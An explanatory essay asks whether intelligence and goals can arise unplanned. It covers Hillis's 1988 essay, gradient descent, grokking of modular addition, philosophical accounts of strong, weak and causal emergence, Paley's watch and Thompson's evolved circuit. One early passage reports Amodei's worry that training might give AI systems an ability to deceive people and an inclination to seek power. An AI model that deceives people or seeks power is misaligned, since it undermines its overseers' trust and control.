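# Can intelligence and goals arise unplanned from simple parts?

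## The question and its background

A whole shows emergence when it has properties or regularities that its individual parts lack. A snowflake, for example, has branches and sixfold symmetry, though no water molecule has either. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), W. Daniel Hillis asked whether thought could arise the same way. He wondered whether an engineer who wired together enough simple artificial neurons would find that, past some critical size, the network had begun to think. The question was partly practical for Hillis, a computer scientist who co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, served as its chief scientist, and worked with parallel computers of tens of thousands of processors.

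The idea that intelligence could arise unplanned from simple parts is attractive partly because something similar happens in water. The forces between water molecules follow rules that look far simpler than an ice crystal, yet those rules produce ice crystals, steam and whirlpools. If intelligence arose the same way, a builder could skip the hardest part of the work, which is finding out what intelligence is. Hillis suspected that the idea also appeals to people who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind. It lets them grant that thought has physical causes and still hold that nobody will ever explain it, which gives them "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". He complained that the idea is useless to an engineer, because it doesn't explain how to build the network or why it should work.

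Hillis did not conclude that builders must understand everything first. Physicists can simulate a fluid with identical particles that move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and bounce off each other. Real molecules don't move this way, but vortices and turbulence still appear because the model conserves energy and the number of particles. However, the physicists knew enough about fluids to choose which features to keep. Hillis had also evolved programs that sorted numbers well, though he could not explain in detail how they worked.

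Hillis ended the essay with a guess about how a machine might become intelligent. He introduced it with a parable, which he asked readers to take as a story and not a theory. Some early apes imitate each other's cries. The catchiest "songs" spread, and some eventually carry useful information, so apes with a better memory for songs do better. In this story, human intelligence is the partnership of the apes and the songs. An emergent machine would take the place of the apes. It would not itself be intelligent, but intelligence might grow on it once it was "inoculated with human knowledge", much as one teaches a child and with the same danger of bad ideas taking hold. Hillis called the whole scheme a dream, but he also estimated how much memory it would take. People seem to commit no more than a few bits per second to long-term memory, so he estimated that an intelligent machine would need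 to store about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, which was well within the reach of computers in 1988.

### Three questions that run together

Hillis asked about intelligence, but recent writing about AI tends to slide from that question into others. For example, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Within a few paragraphs, the essay moves from mechanisms nobody designed, to the difficulty of predicting them, to the possibility that training will give a system both an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power.

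That passage contains three questions: whether intelligence can arise without anyone planning it, whether goals can, and whether anyone could have foreseen either. Evidence on one may have little bearing on the others. For example, a system could be skilled at composing convincing lies without having any lasting tendency to use that skill for something. Foresight also differs from planning. Meteorologists foresee storms that nobody planned, and a company can plan for its next model to be good at mathematics and spend millions of dollars on it without knowing how good it will be until training ends.

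"Intelligence" here means the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task, so a pocket calculator does not have it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also consider how a system gets its answers. For them, an intelligent system solves many problems with a few concepts that it can carry from one field to another, as physicists carried the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. By that standard, they judged intelligence in language models unproven. The first definition, though, depends only on the range of problems a system can solve. Whether such a system has any conscious experience is a separate question that its success at solving problems does not settle.

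### Selection, networks and training

Evolution by natural selection is the only process known to have produced intelligence without a designer. It requires that individuals in a population differ, that these differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that offspring tend to resemble their parents. Small advantages then compound over generations. If one in a thousand members of an asexual population carries a variant, and carriers leave one per cent more offspring than the rest, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by one per cent a generation, and half the population has the variant after about 700 generations. Random copying errors keep supplying new variants, most of them useless or harmful. Charles Darwin contrasted this process with breeding, in which people choose the parents with a result in mind. Natural selection produced brains without any such plan, and it has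 an objective only in the limited sense that reproductive success ranks the alternatives.

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The weights make up most of the parameters. A single unit can do very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects, although nobody assigns the layers these jobs.

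Developers don't set a neural network's weights by hand. They start them at random values and choose an objective, usually a "loss" that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. In symbols, the new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the loss is the squared error, then the loss is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. A step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64, and the next step moves it to 2.92, where the loss is under 0.03. Evolution has to try out variants and lose most of them, whereas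 gradient descent calculates a promising change directly. But in both processes, each step depends on how well the current version works, not on a plan for a finished product.

A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers call this stage pre-training and follow it with further training to make the model a usable assistant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters to process each token. Kimi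 K3, which appeared in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest model with published weights at that time.

As Hillis guessed, people did put human knowledge into networks of simple units, but his figure for the storage looks far too small. At four bits each, the precision DeepSeek uses for most of them, 1.6 trillion parameters take up more than 6 × 10¹² bits, about sixty times the top of his range. The comparison is not quite fair, since he was estimating what one adult knows, compactly stored. The larger difference is that Hillis pictured a substrate that emerges first and receives human knowledge afterwards, whereas a network with random weights does nothing useful until it has been trained on text. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence "knowledge-out" when simple parts under simple rules produce complex structure,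 as in a snowflake, and "knowledge-in" when a system draws its structure from an environment that is already complex, as organisms, economies and language models do. If they are right, the snowflake was a poor comparison for a language model, because much of the model's intricate structure was already in the text.

Not all of it comes from imitation, however. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier report from the same company, describes an unusually simple case. The developers started with a pre-trained language model and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They rewarded it only for a correct final answer and for using the required format, and gave it no worked solutions to copy. The model produced 16 answers to each question. Each answer's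 score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 were right, each right answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training would adjust the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers grew longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its own steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had explicitly taught it to do so.

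It is less clear how much of this the rewards created. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work that found the same self-checking at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model had probably already picked up some of the habit from human text in which people correct themselves, and the rewards made it more frequent and more useful.

### What developers choose and what training fills in

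Developers make many choices when they train a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the training data, code and intermediate versions. After a main stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the team continued training on 100 billion more, which it had selected to strengthen mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and it deliberately included examples of step-by-step reasoning. So "unplanned" here means that the developers did not write the procedures the model uses, even though they had particular abilities in mind. Amodei likewise says that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the mechanisms form from those ingredients.

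In a small enough network, one can see exactly what was planned and what was not. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They chose the architecture (a single layer of the transformer design that language models use), the data (a random-looking 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums) and the objective (predicting the answer, with a penalty on large weights), but they built in no method for adding.

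The network at first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get new sums right, and the researchers found from its trained weights that it was using trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. It adds two numbers by adding their rotations, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as 113 leads back to 0. For each candidate answer *c*, it then rotates back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of the angle that remains, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. At a single frequency *w*, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the cosines for five frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it.

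Chance played a large part in producing those five frequencies, according to He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a simpler network of 512 neurons on a clock with 23 hours and found that each neuron settled on a single frequency. They proved how this happens for a mathematically convenient version of the network. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows exponentially faster than the rest. The circle appeared in every run, but each neuron's final frequency depended on its starting values.

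The researchers wanted a network that could add, so they planned the ability but not the method. The question of goals does not arise, since the network only turns two numbers into a third. He and colleagues can predict from a neuron's starting weights which frequency it will probably end up with, but only after other people had worked on the same toy problem for several years. Going by its dimensions, the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has a little over 200,000 parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about seven million times as many.

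## What emergence means and what it explains

The network that learned to add on a clock can do something that none of its units can, so its addition is emergent in the broad sense. But that sense also covers properties that puzzle nobody. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, mentions a bronze statue that has a mass of one kilogram, though none of its parts does. People who call a mind or an ant colony emergent usually mean something stricter. They have meant at least three different things, with very different consequences for whether anyone can foresee what a system will do.

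### Properties that nobody could deduce

The strictest sense of emergence comes from a group of British philosophers, and C. D. Broad developed it most fully in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad held that the properties of a compound such as silver chloride depend entirely on its ingredients and their arrangement, so silver and chlorine combined in the same way always give the same result. But he thought nobody could deduce those properties, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of silver and chlorine on their own or in other compounds. A chemist would have to make some silver chloride and examine it. The laws that connect ingredients to compound would then be basic laws of nature, in addition to those of physics.

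Chemistry turned out to be a bad example of emergence. From the late 1920s, quantum mechanics explained how atoms bond, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* dates the decline of Broad's school from then. Broad had accepted that compounds might turn out to be explainable, but he didn't say the same of sensations. He thought that even a "mathematical archangel" who knew the whole structure of the physical world and could do any calculation could not predict what it is like to see blue.

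In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what seeing red is like, and that one can coherently imagine a physical duplicate of this world without consciousness. He thinks everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics, would follow from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness, at least for a being with unlimited powers of calculation.

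### Kim's objection

Kim thought that strong emergence could not let emergent properties make a difference, which is what its defenders most want. Suppose that thirst is strongly emergent and makes someone decide to fetch a glass of water. The decision depends on a brain state, B, and whenever B occurs the decision occurs too, whatever happened before. So thirst can cause the decision only by causing B, which philosophers call downward causation because something at a higher level changes something at a lower one. But thirst also depends on a brain state, A, and A already seems sufficient to cause B. Either thirst contributes nothing to causing B, or B has two complete causes every time, like a target that two people happen to hit with stones at the same moment.

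The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* sets out the argument's several premises, and philosophers have rejected each of them. One premise is that emergent properties depend on what is happening in the brain at the same time. Some strong emergentists reply that the brain state causes the thirst, which then exists in its own right. This makes the thirst less dependent on the brain state, but it does not explain why B would need thirst as a cause when A came first. Kim also warned against weakening the dependence too much. If the same brain state only sometimes came with thirst, there would be little reason to say that thirst emerged from it.

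The argument also assumes that emergent properties are real and have effects. Eliminativists deny that they are real, which is harder to maintain about one's own thirst than about economies. Epiphenomenalists accept that thirst is real but deny that it has effects. The argument doesn't apply to their view, but their view has the strange implication that a person who says "I'm thirsty" isn't saying it because of the feeling. Chalmers takes no firm position on whether consciousness has effects.

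Kim himself wanted to give up the assumption that thirst is distinct from the brain state. If each instance of thirst just is a brain event, there is only one cause. A popular compromise holds that each episode of thirst is a brain event, but that thirst in general is not one type of brain event, because an octopus might be thirsty with a very different brain. This lets psychology remain a subject of its own, but it gives up strong emergence, since no episode of thirst can then do anything that the brain event cannot.

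Most strong emergentists instead deny that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. A new force that appeared only in brains would not contradict the basic equations of physics, which take forces or energies as inputs but do not specify which ones exist. Measurements of neurons should reveal such a force, however, and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for one. Chalmers knows of no compelling example either, and suspects that if there is one, it will be in quantum measurement.

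Finally, Kim assumed that it would be absurd for every effect to have two complete causes. That is true if the causes are independent, like the two stones. But if a slightly different pattern of neurons had fired, the person would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for the glass. Thirst is the feature of the brain state that mattered, not a second, independent cause. This seems the best defense of ordinary psychological explanation, and it works because thirst has no causal powers of its own. Anyone who claims that it does must deny that physical causes are sufficient, and so must predict something about brains that nobody has observed.

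### Properties that take a simulation to find

In computer science and the study of complex systems, emergence usually has a milder meaning. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines it for any system made of small parts whose states change according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule over and over and seeing what happens.

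Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells that are either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies. All the cells change at once, and there are no other rules. The pattern below is a "glider", with live cells shown as #.

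```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells each have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right. The rules contain nothing about movement, and no cell has moved, since cells only switch on and off.

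A glider in empty space repeats its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. We can work out that it will move a million cells in four million steps without running them. So a lone glider's path is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, although gliders are many people's favourite example of emergence.

The "R-pentomino" behaves very differently. It also has five cells: a vertical line of three, with one more cell to the right of the top one and another to the left of the middle one. Over the first eight steps the number of live cells goes 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18. The pattern then spreads in all directions, throwing out gliders and building small stable objects that later debris often destroys. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* gives the same figure and lists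 what remains: eight blocks, six gliders, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a loaf and a ship. These contain 116 live cells. The OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in an encyclopedia of number sequences, also shows the count staying at 116 after step 1,102. Apart from the gliders, which fly off, everything fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau admitted that he had no proof that simulation is the only way to find this out. He relied on experience, since people have studied the Game of Life closely and have found no shortcut. Mathematicians do know that no single method can tell, for every possible starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle. This follows from Alan Turing's work on computers, because one can build a working computer out of gliders in the game. The result leaves open whether there is a shortcut for the R-pentomino in particular.

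A second difficulty with the definition is that *derivable only by simulation* sounds like a fact about what people can work out. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Wilson's (2013) objection that Bedau's concept therefore concerns knowledge and not the world. Bedau had insisted that it concerns the world, because what counts is which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through all 1,103 steps. He may be right, but anyone trying to forecast a system has the same problem whether no shortcut exists or one exists that nobody has found. Bedau also mentioned a looser version of the concept that covers derivations too long for any human to follow.

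Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules, so whether it counts as emergent depends on what people expect and can change over time. According to LifeWiki, Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed the first glider anyone ever saw at step 69 of the R-pentomino's evolution. The glider was unexpected then, but it no longer surprises anyone who has read about the game. Bedau's definition has the advantage that a phenomenon does not stop being emergent when people get used to it.

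Weak emergence also allows more prediction than the R-pentomino suggests. To find out whether a particular random pattern will soon produce a glider, one generally has to run it. But Bedau pointed out that one can run many random patterns and count how many do, which yields a simple statistical law giving the odds for the next random pattern before anyone runs it. So a person can know a good deal about a kind of system without being able to predict what a single one will do.

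### Why unplanned intelligence needs only the weak kind

In Conway's Game of Life, the R-pentomino leaves behind a boat and a loaf that nobody planned, yet both follow with certainty from the rules. A property can therefore be completely unplanned without being strongly emergent.

Intelligence gives no reason to believe in strong emergence. If intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, a system is intelligent because of what it does, and Kim argued that any property defined this way is reducible. One first defines the property by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, might be a state that injury causes and that leads to avoidance. One then finds the physical state that fits the definition, and it follows from the lower-level facts that the system has the property. Kim doubted that this works for how pain feels, but it should work for solving equations. The same reasoning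 applies to goals if having a goal depends only on how a system behaves and what produces that behaviour. Chalmers, who believes in strong emergence, also considers the abilities of neural networks and the intelligence that evolution produced to be deducible in principle.

A computer runs an artificial network by calculating the output from the weights and the input, and anyone with the same numbers can check the arithmetic. The training program calculates those weights from the starting weights, the examples in order and any random numbers it draws. A strongly emergent power could therefore affect the network's answers only by making the chip's arithmetic go wrong. Explaining why a network can do mathematics doesn't require such a power.

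Some of what networks do may not even be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because there may be a way to predict it without simulation. Before Nanda and colleagues studied their small network, the only known way to learn how it would answer was to run it. Afterwards they could predict its answers from a short formula. Nobody knows how often the same thing will happen with larger networks. Calling their abilities weakly emergent is fair given what people know now, but it is risky because it implies that nobody will ever find such a shortcut.

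Weak emergence also removes the "reassuring fog" that Hillis complained about. If intelligence is weakly emergent, it may be surprising and take a lot of computation to predict, but all of it can be explained.

### Descriptions that leave most things out

The formula for the clock network is useful because it ignores nearly everything about the network. Physicists and statisticians often use "emergence" to mean this kind of simplification, where a coarse-grained description of the whole uses far fewer variables and still predicts what happens next.

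The physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known case for such descriptions in a 1972 essay, *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them. New regularities appear at each scale, and finding them takes as much original research as finding the laws of particles. Physicists call a theory built on such regularities an effective theory. It uses only the quantities that matter at one scale and holds only within certain limits. The theory of fluids, for example, uses density, pressure and velocity, without reference to molecules. This is why the simplified particles that Hillis described could still produce realistic vortices.

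The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a definition based on this idea in his online notebook *Emergent Properties*. A coarse set of variables emerges from a detailed set if two conditions hold. The detailed variables must determine the coarse ones, as the positions and speeds of molecules determine the temperature of a gas. The coarse variables must also be more efficient to predict than the detailed ones, with efficiency measured using information theory. He proved that the laws of heat emerge in this sense from the mechanics of molecules for a simple ideal gas.

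A glider shows how large the saving can be. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a complete description of one moment takes a million bits, one for each cell. If the grid contains only a single glider, about 24 bits are enough to specify its position, which of its four shapes it is in, and which of four directions it is heading. The update rule is also far simpler, because the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. But the short description fails as soon as the glider hits something, and then one has to track the individual cells again.

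The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further, claiming that a coarse description of a system can capture more about causes than a detailed one. His measure, effective information, is how much a system's chosen state reveals about its next state when each possible state is chosen equally often. It equals *H*(next) − *H*(next | chosen), where *H* is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state when the chosen state is unknown, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains when it is known.

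A simple example is a system with four states. From any of the first three, it jumps at random to one of those three, possibly the same one. From the fourth, it always stays where it is. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in the fourth state removes all of this uncertainty. Knowing that it started in one of the other three leaves three equally likely possibilities, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − ¾ × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. A coarser description groups the first three states as "moving" and calls the fourth "still". Each of these two states always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets them equally often, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The coarser description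 therefore has 1 bit of effective information, more than the detailed one, and Hoel calls a gain like this causal emergence.

The review *Emergence* (2025) describes a study in which Klein and colleagues applied the measure to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. They generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The review also notes two practical limits. Researchers must choose how to group the states before they can apply the measure, and the calculation requires too much computation for large systems.

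The four-state example has a deeper problem, because the coarse description's whole gain comes from changing how often one tries each state. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in the moving group three-quarters of the time, while setting the two lumps equally often puts it there only half the time. If one sets the lumps in the ratio three to one, the coarse description also scores 0.81. If one instead sets the detailed states so that the moving group and the still state each come up half the time, the detailed description also scores 1. Hoel can reply that one should study causes at the level of lumps by experimenting on lumps, and that trying each option equally often is the natural way to do it. Still, the coarse description contains no information about the future that the detailed one lacks. Its advantage is the one in Shalizi's definition, that it predicts its own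 variable perfectly and requires tracking much less.

Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). He now starts from a notion of causation intended to hold up under different background assumptions, including how often one tries each state. He also divides causation among all the scales that contribute to it, rather than looking for one best scale, and calls a system more complex when more scales contribute. This suits a brain better, since neurons, circuits and whole regions may all explain part of what it does. But no general measure can replace showing, for each system, that the coarse description predicts what happens.

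### Whether "it's emergent" explains anything

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, criticized people who say "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" and stop there. Everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so the statement rules out almost nothing. It yields no new predictions, yet people who accept it feel that they have learned something. Yudkowsky suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" in such sentences and checking whether they convey any less. He had no objection to saying that one thing emerges from another if the speaker goes on to give a specific model, such as quantum theory's account of how chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms.

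*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "emergent" works like "recursive". Someone told that a sorting program is recursive can't yet write the program, but knows to look among programs that call themselves. Likewise, someone told that consciousness is an emergent property of the brain learns that single neurons are not conscious. A hive mind made of people would be different, because its members are already conscious.

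The comparison supports emergence less than it seems to, because "recursive" has an exact meaning that narrows the search a lot. Another contributor commented that the reply's definition of emergence also covers a house that is fit to live in and a brain that weighs more than a kilogram. Calling consciousness emergent in this sense means that brains are conscious and neurons are not, which hardly anyone doubted. Yudkowsky had already noticed in 2009 that his critics kept assuring him the word had a useful meaning, and that it was "a different meaning every time". Bedau's and Chalmers's definitions differ enough to show that he had a point.

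Even so, the word "emergence" is useful when someone believes the explanation it rules out. People used to think that a queen bee directed the work of her hive. If the hive's order instead emerges from what individual bees do, biologists should study how the bees respond to one another rather than the queen's commands. Similarly, saying that a network's method of adding emerged in training means that no programmer wrote it. That is true and worth knowing, but it doesn't describe the method.

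A claim of emergence becomes a real explanation when it comes with a mechanism and a large-scale description. For example, Nanda and colleagues could say that addition in their network emerges from rotations at five frequencies. This implies that the network needs those five frequencies and hardly any others, and their removal tests confirmed it. The statement passes Yudkowsky's test because it would lose that prediction if "emerges from" were replaced with "is magically produced by".

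Strong emergence may prove useful in the study of consciousness, but it isn't needed to explain how a machine or an animal solves problems. Weak emergence is a useful warning that predicting a system may take as much computation as running it, as long as people remember that shortcuts are often found later. The third sense, a coarse description that predicts well, is the most useful because a person can apply it before the system has run. Saying only that intelligence emerged from training provides no such description. It means that nobody wrote the intelligence in and that no single unit has it, which is no reason to expect any particular ability or goal in the next network.

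## How emergence differs from design

When people call a network's abilities emergent, they often mean only that nobody designed them, which is also true of things as different as an eye and a snowflake. Unlike a snowflake, an eye is good for something, and its parts have the shapes they do partly for that reason. Before Darwin, most people who wrote about the origin of such things chose between a designer and blind chance, and the best-known argument for a designer depends on there being only those two options.

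### Paley's watch

The English clergyman William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), imagined finding a watch on a heath. He could believe that a stone had lain there for ever, but not the watch. Its spring, chain and wheels turn a pointer at a steady rate, and they would fail to do so if they had other shapes or stood in another order. So the watch must have had a maker who understood it and meant it to tell the time. Paley then made the same argument about the eye, which forms an image by bending light, as a telescope does. An eye under water needs a more strongly curved lens than an eye in air, and fish do have rounder lenses than land animals. The argument comes to this:

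1. The parts of an eye are fitted to a purpose, namely seeing.
2. Parts fitted to a purpose must come from a mind that had the purpose.
3. Therefore the eye comes from such a mind.

Many readers have taken Paley to be arguing from resemblance instead. On that reading, the eye is like a telescope, telescopes have makers, and similar effects usually have similar causes, so the eye probably has a maker too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* separates the two arguments and presents Paley as giving the one in the list, with the watch as a worked example.

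David Hume had already attacked the argument from resemblance in a book published in 1779. He denied that the world is much like a machine, since it resembles a living thing at least as closely, and that similar effects must have similar causes. He also questioned whether order must come from a mind. He argued that we can learn only from experience where order comes from, and we see trees produce orderly new trees without knowing anything about that order. The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Arguments for God's Existence*, thinks that Hume's criticisms "entirely lose their bite" if Paley was not relying on a resemblance. That goes too far, because Hume's point about the origin of order doesn't depend on one.

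Hume had no good account of how order could begin without design. A sceptic in his dialogue suggests that matter, shuffled for long enough, would eventually fall into arrangements that hold together and therefore last. Another character objects that animals have more than they need for survival, such as a second eye, and the sceptic grants that the theory is incomplete. Paley considered and dismissed a similar theory, that living things are the survivors of every possible form. He replied that nobody sees new forms appearing, and that if every form had once existed, there ought to be centaurs and mermaids, or at least nations of people without fingernails.

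These objections work against complexity arising in a single chance event, but not against small inherited differences that add up. Paley came close to this idea when he imagined a watch that makes other watches. He thought it would only increase our admiration for whoever made the first one, and he would be right if every copy were identical. But if the copies differed slightly and the better timekeepers made more copies, later watches could keep better time than the first without any watchmaker improving them. Some self-copying computer programs have since improved in this way.

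Darwin's theory removed the premise that parts fitted to a purpose must come from a mind, but kept the premise that living things have such parts. Eyes are still for seeing, in the sense that animals have them because their ancestors saw better than their rivals and left more offspring. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, Darwin (1958) recalled that Paley's design argument had once seemed conclusive to him, but wrote that it "fails, now that the law of natural selection has been discovered". He added that the hinge of a bivalve shell, unlike the hinge of a door, need not have had an intelligent maker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* points out that natural selection just has to be a possible explanation to refute the claim that things without knowledge can serve an end only if a mind directs them. Biologists have separately established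 that it is the true explanation of eyes.

Daniel Dennett calls what Darwin discovered "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the chick then gets all the food, but the chick doesn't know the reason and nobody else thought of it either. Dennett accepts that natural selection designs things. But the word "design" then applies equally to eyes and telescopes, and we need another word to say that somebody had the telescope in mind beforehand.

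People can also be competent without understanding much of what they do. Hume imagined admiring a fine ship, then discovering that its carpenter was a "stupid mechanic" who had copied an art that others had improved over ages of trial and error. The carpenter intended to build a ship, but he could not have explained why it had the shape it did.

### Three questions about an outcome

Asking whether something is designed or emergent forces all these cases into two groups. It works better to ask three questions about a particular outcome:

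- Did someone represent it in advance and arrange the parts to produce it?
- Was it kept because of its effects?
- Is it a by-product, which came along with something else and whose own effects made no difference?

An outcome is a product of design if the answer to the first question is yes, a product of selection if the answer to the second is yes, and a product of both if both answers are yes.

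Sober illustrates a by-product with a child's toy that contains balls of several sizes and a series of shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy sorts out the green balls because they are small, and they would still fall through if someone painted them red, so the sorting by colour is a by-product of the sorting by size.

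Paley accepted that some useful properties are by-products. Cabinet-makers in his day polished mahogany with the rough skin of the dogfish, and he agreed that the skin had not become rough for their benefit. But he thought there was little room for such cases in living things. Quartz is a similar case. It is piezoelectric, which means that it produces a voltage when squeezed and changes shape slightly under an applied voltage. Krakauer and colleagues describe this as a collective property of the atoms that was never a target of design, learning or selection. Watchmakers later chose quartz because its vibrations keep good time, so a quartz watch is a designed object that relies on a property nobody designed.

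### Hillis's programs and Thompson's circuit

The questions become more useful when a person wants a result and lets selection find a way to get it. Hillis did this with sorting programs, each a list of instructions to compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they were in the wrong order. Three numbers, for example, need three instructions: compare positions one and two, then two and three, then one and two again. Long lists allow a huge variety of programs, some much shorter than others. Hillis started with a population of hundreds of thousands, and each program's chance of surviving depended on how accurately and efficiently it sorted. The survivors combined their instructions to produce offspring, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, the programs sorted very efficiently. Hillis admitted that if they had not worked, he would have had "very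 little idea about how to fix it".

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did the same with a physical circuit. He used a chip made of small cells that software can reconfigure. Each cell can perform various logical operations on signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a square of 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it was connected. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, but Thompson provided none. One cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through a cell, and many people told him the task was impossible.

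He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was

⅒ × |*k*₁*S*₁ − *k*₂*S*₁₀|

where *S*₁ and *S*₁₀ are the total outputs during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of strings chosen by rank, so that the best had about twice as many offspring as the middling ones, and each offspring had 2.7 random changes on average.

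None of the first 50 circuits could tell the two tones apart. The best one held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, and after 650 it had begun to respond differently to the two tones. By generation 3,500 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

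Thompson then froze cells one after another to find out which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had intended the cells to do only digital logic, and human engineers avoid these stray effects because they make a circuit too hard to analyze. But the test scored only the output, so any physical effect that improved the score could survive, even if it was a by-product of the chip's design.

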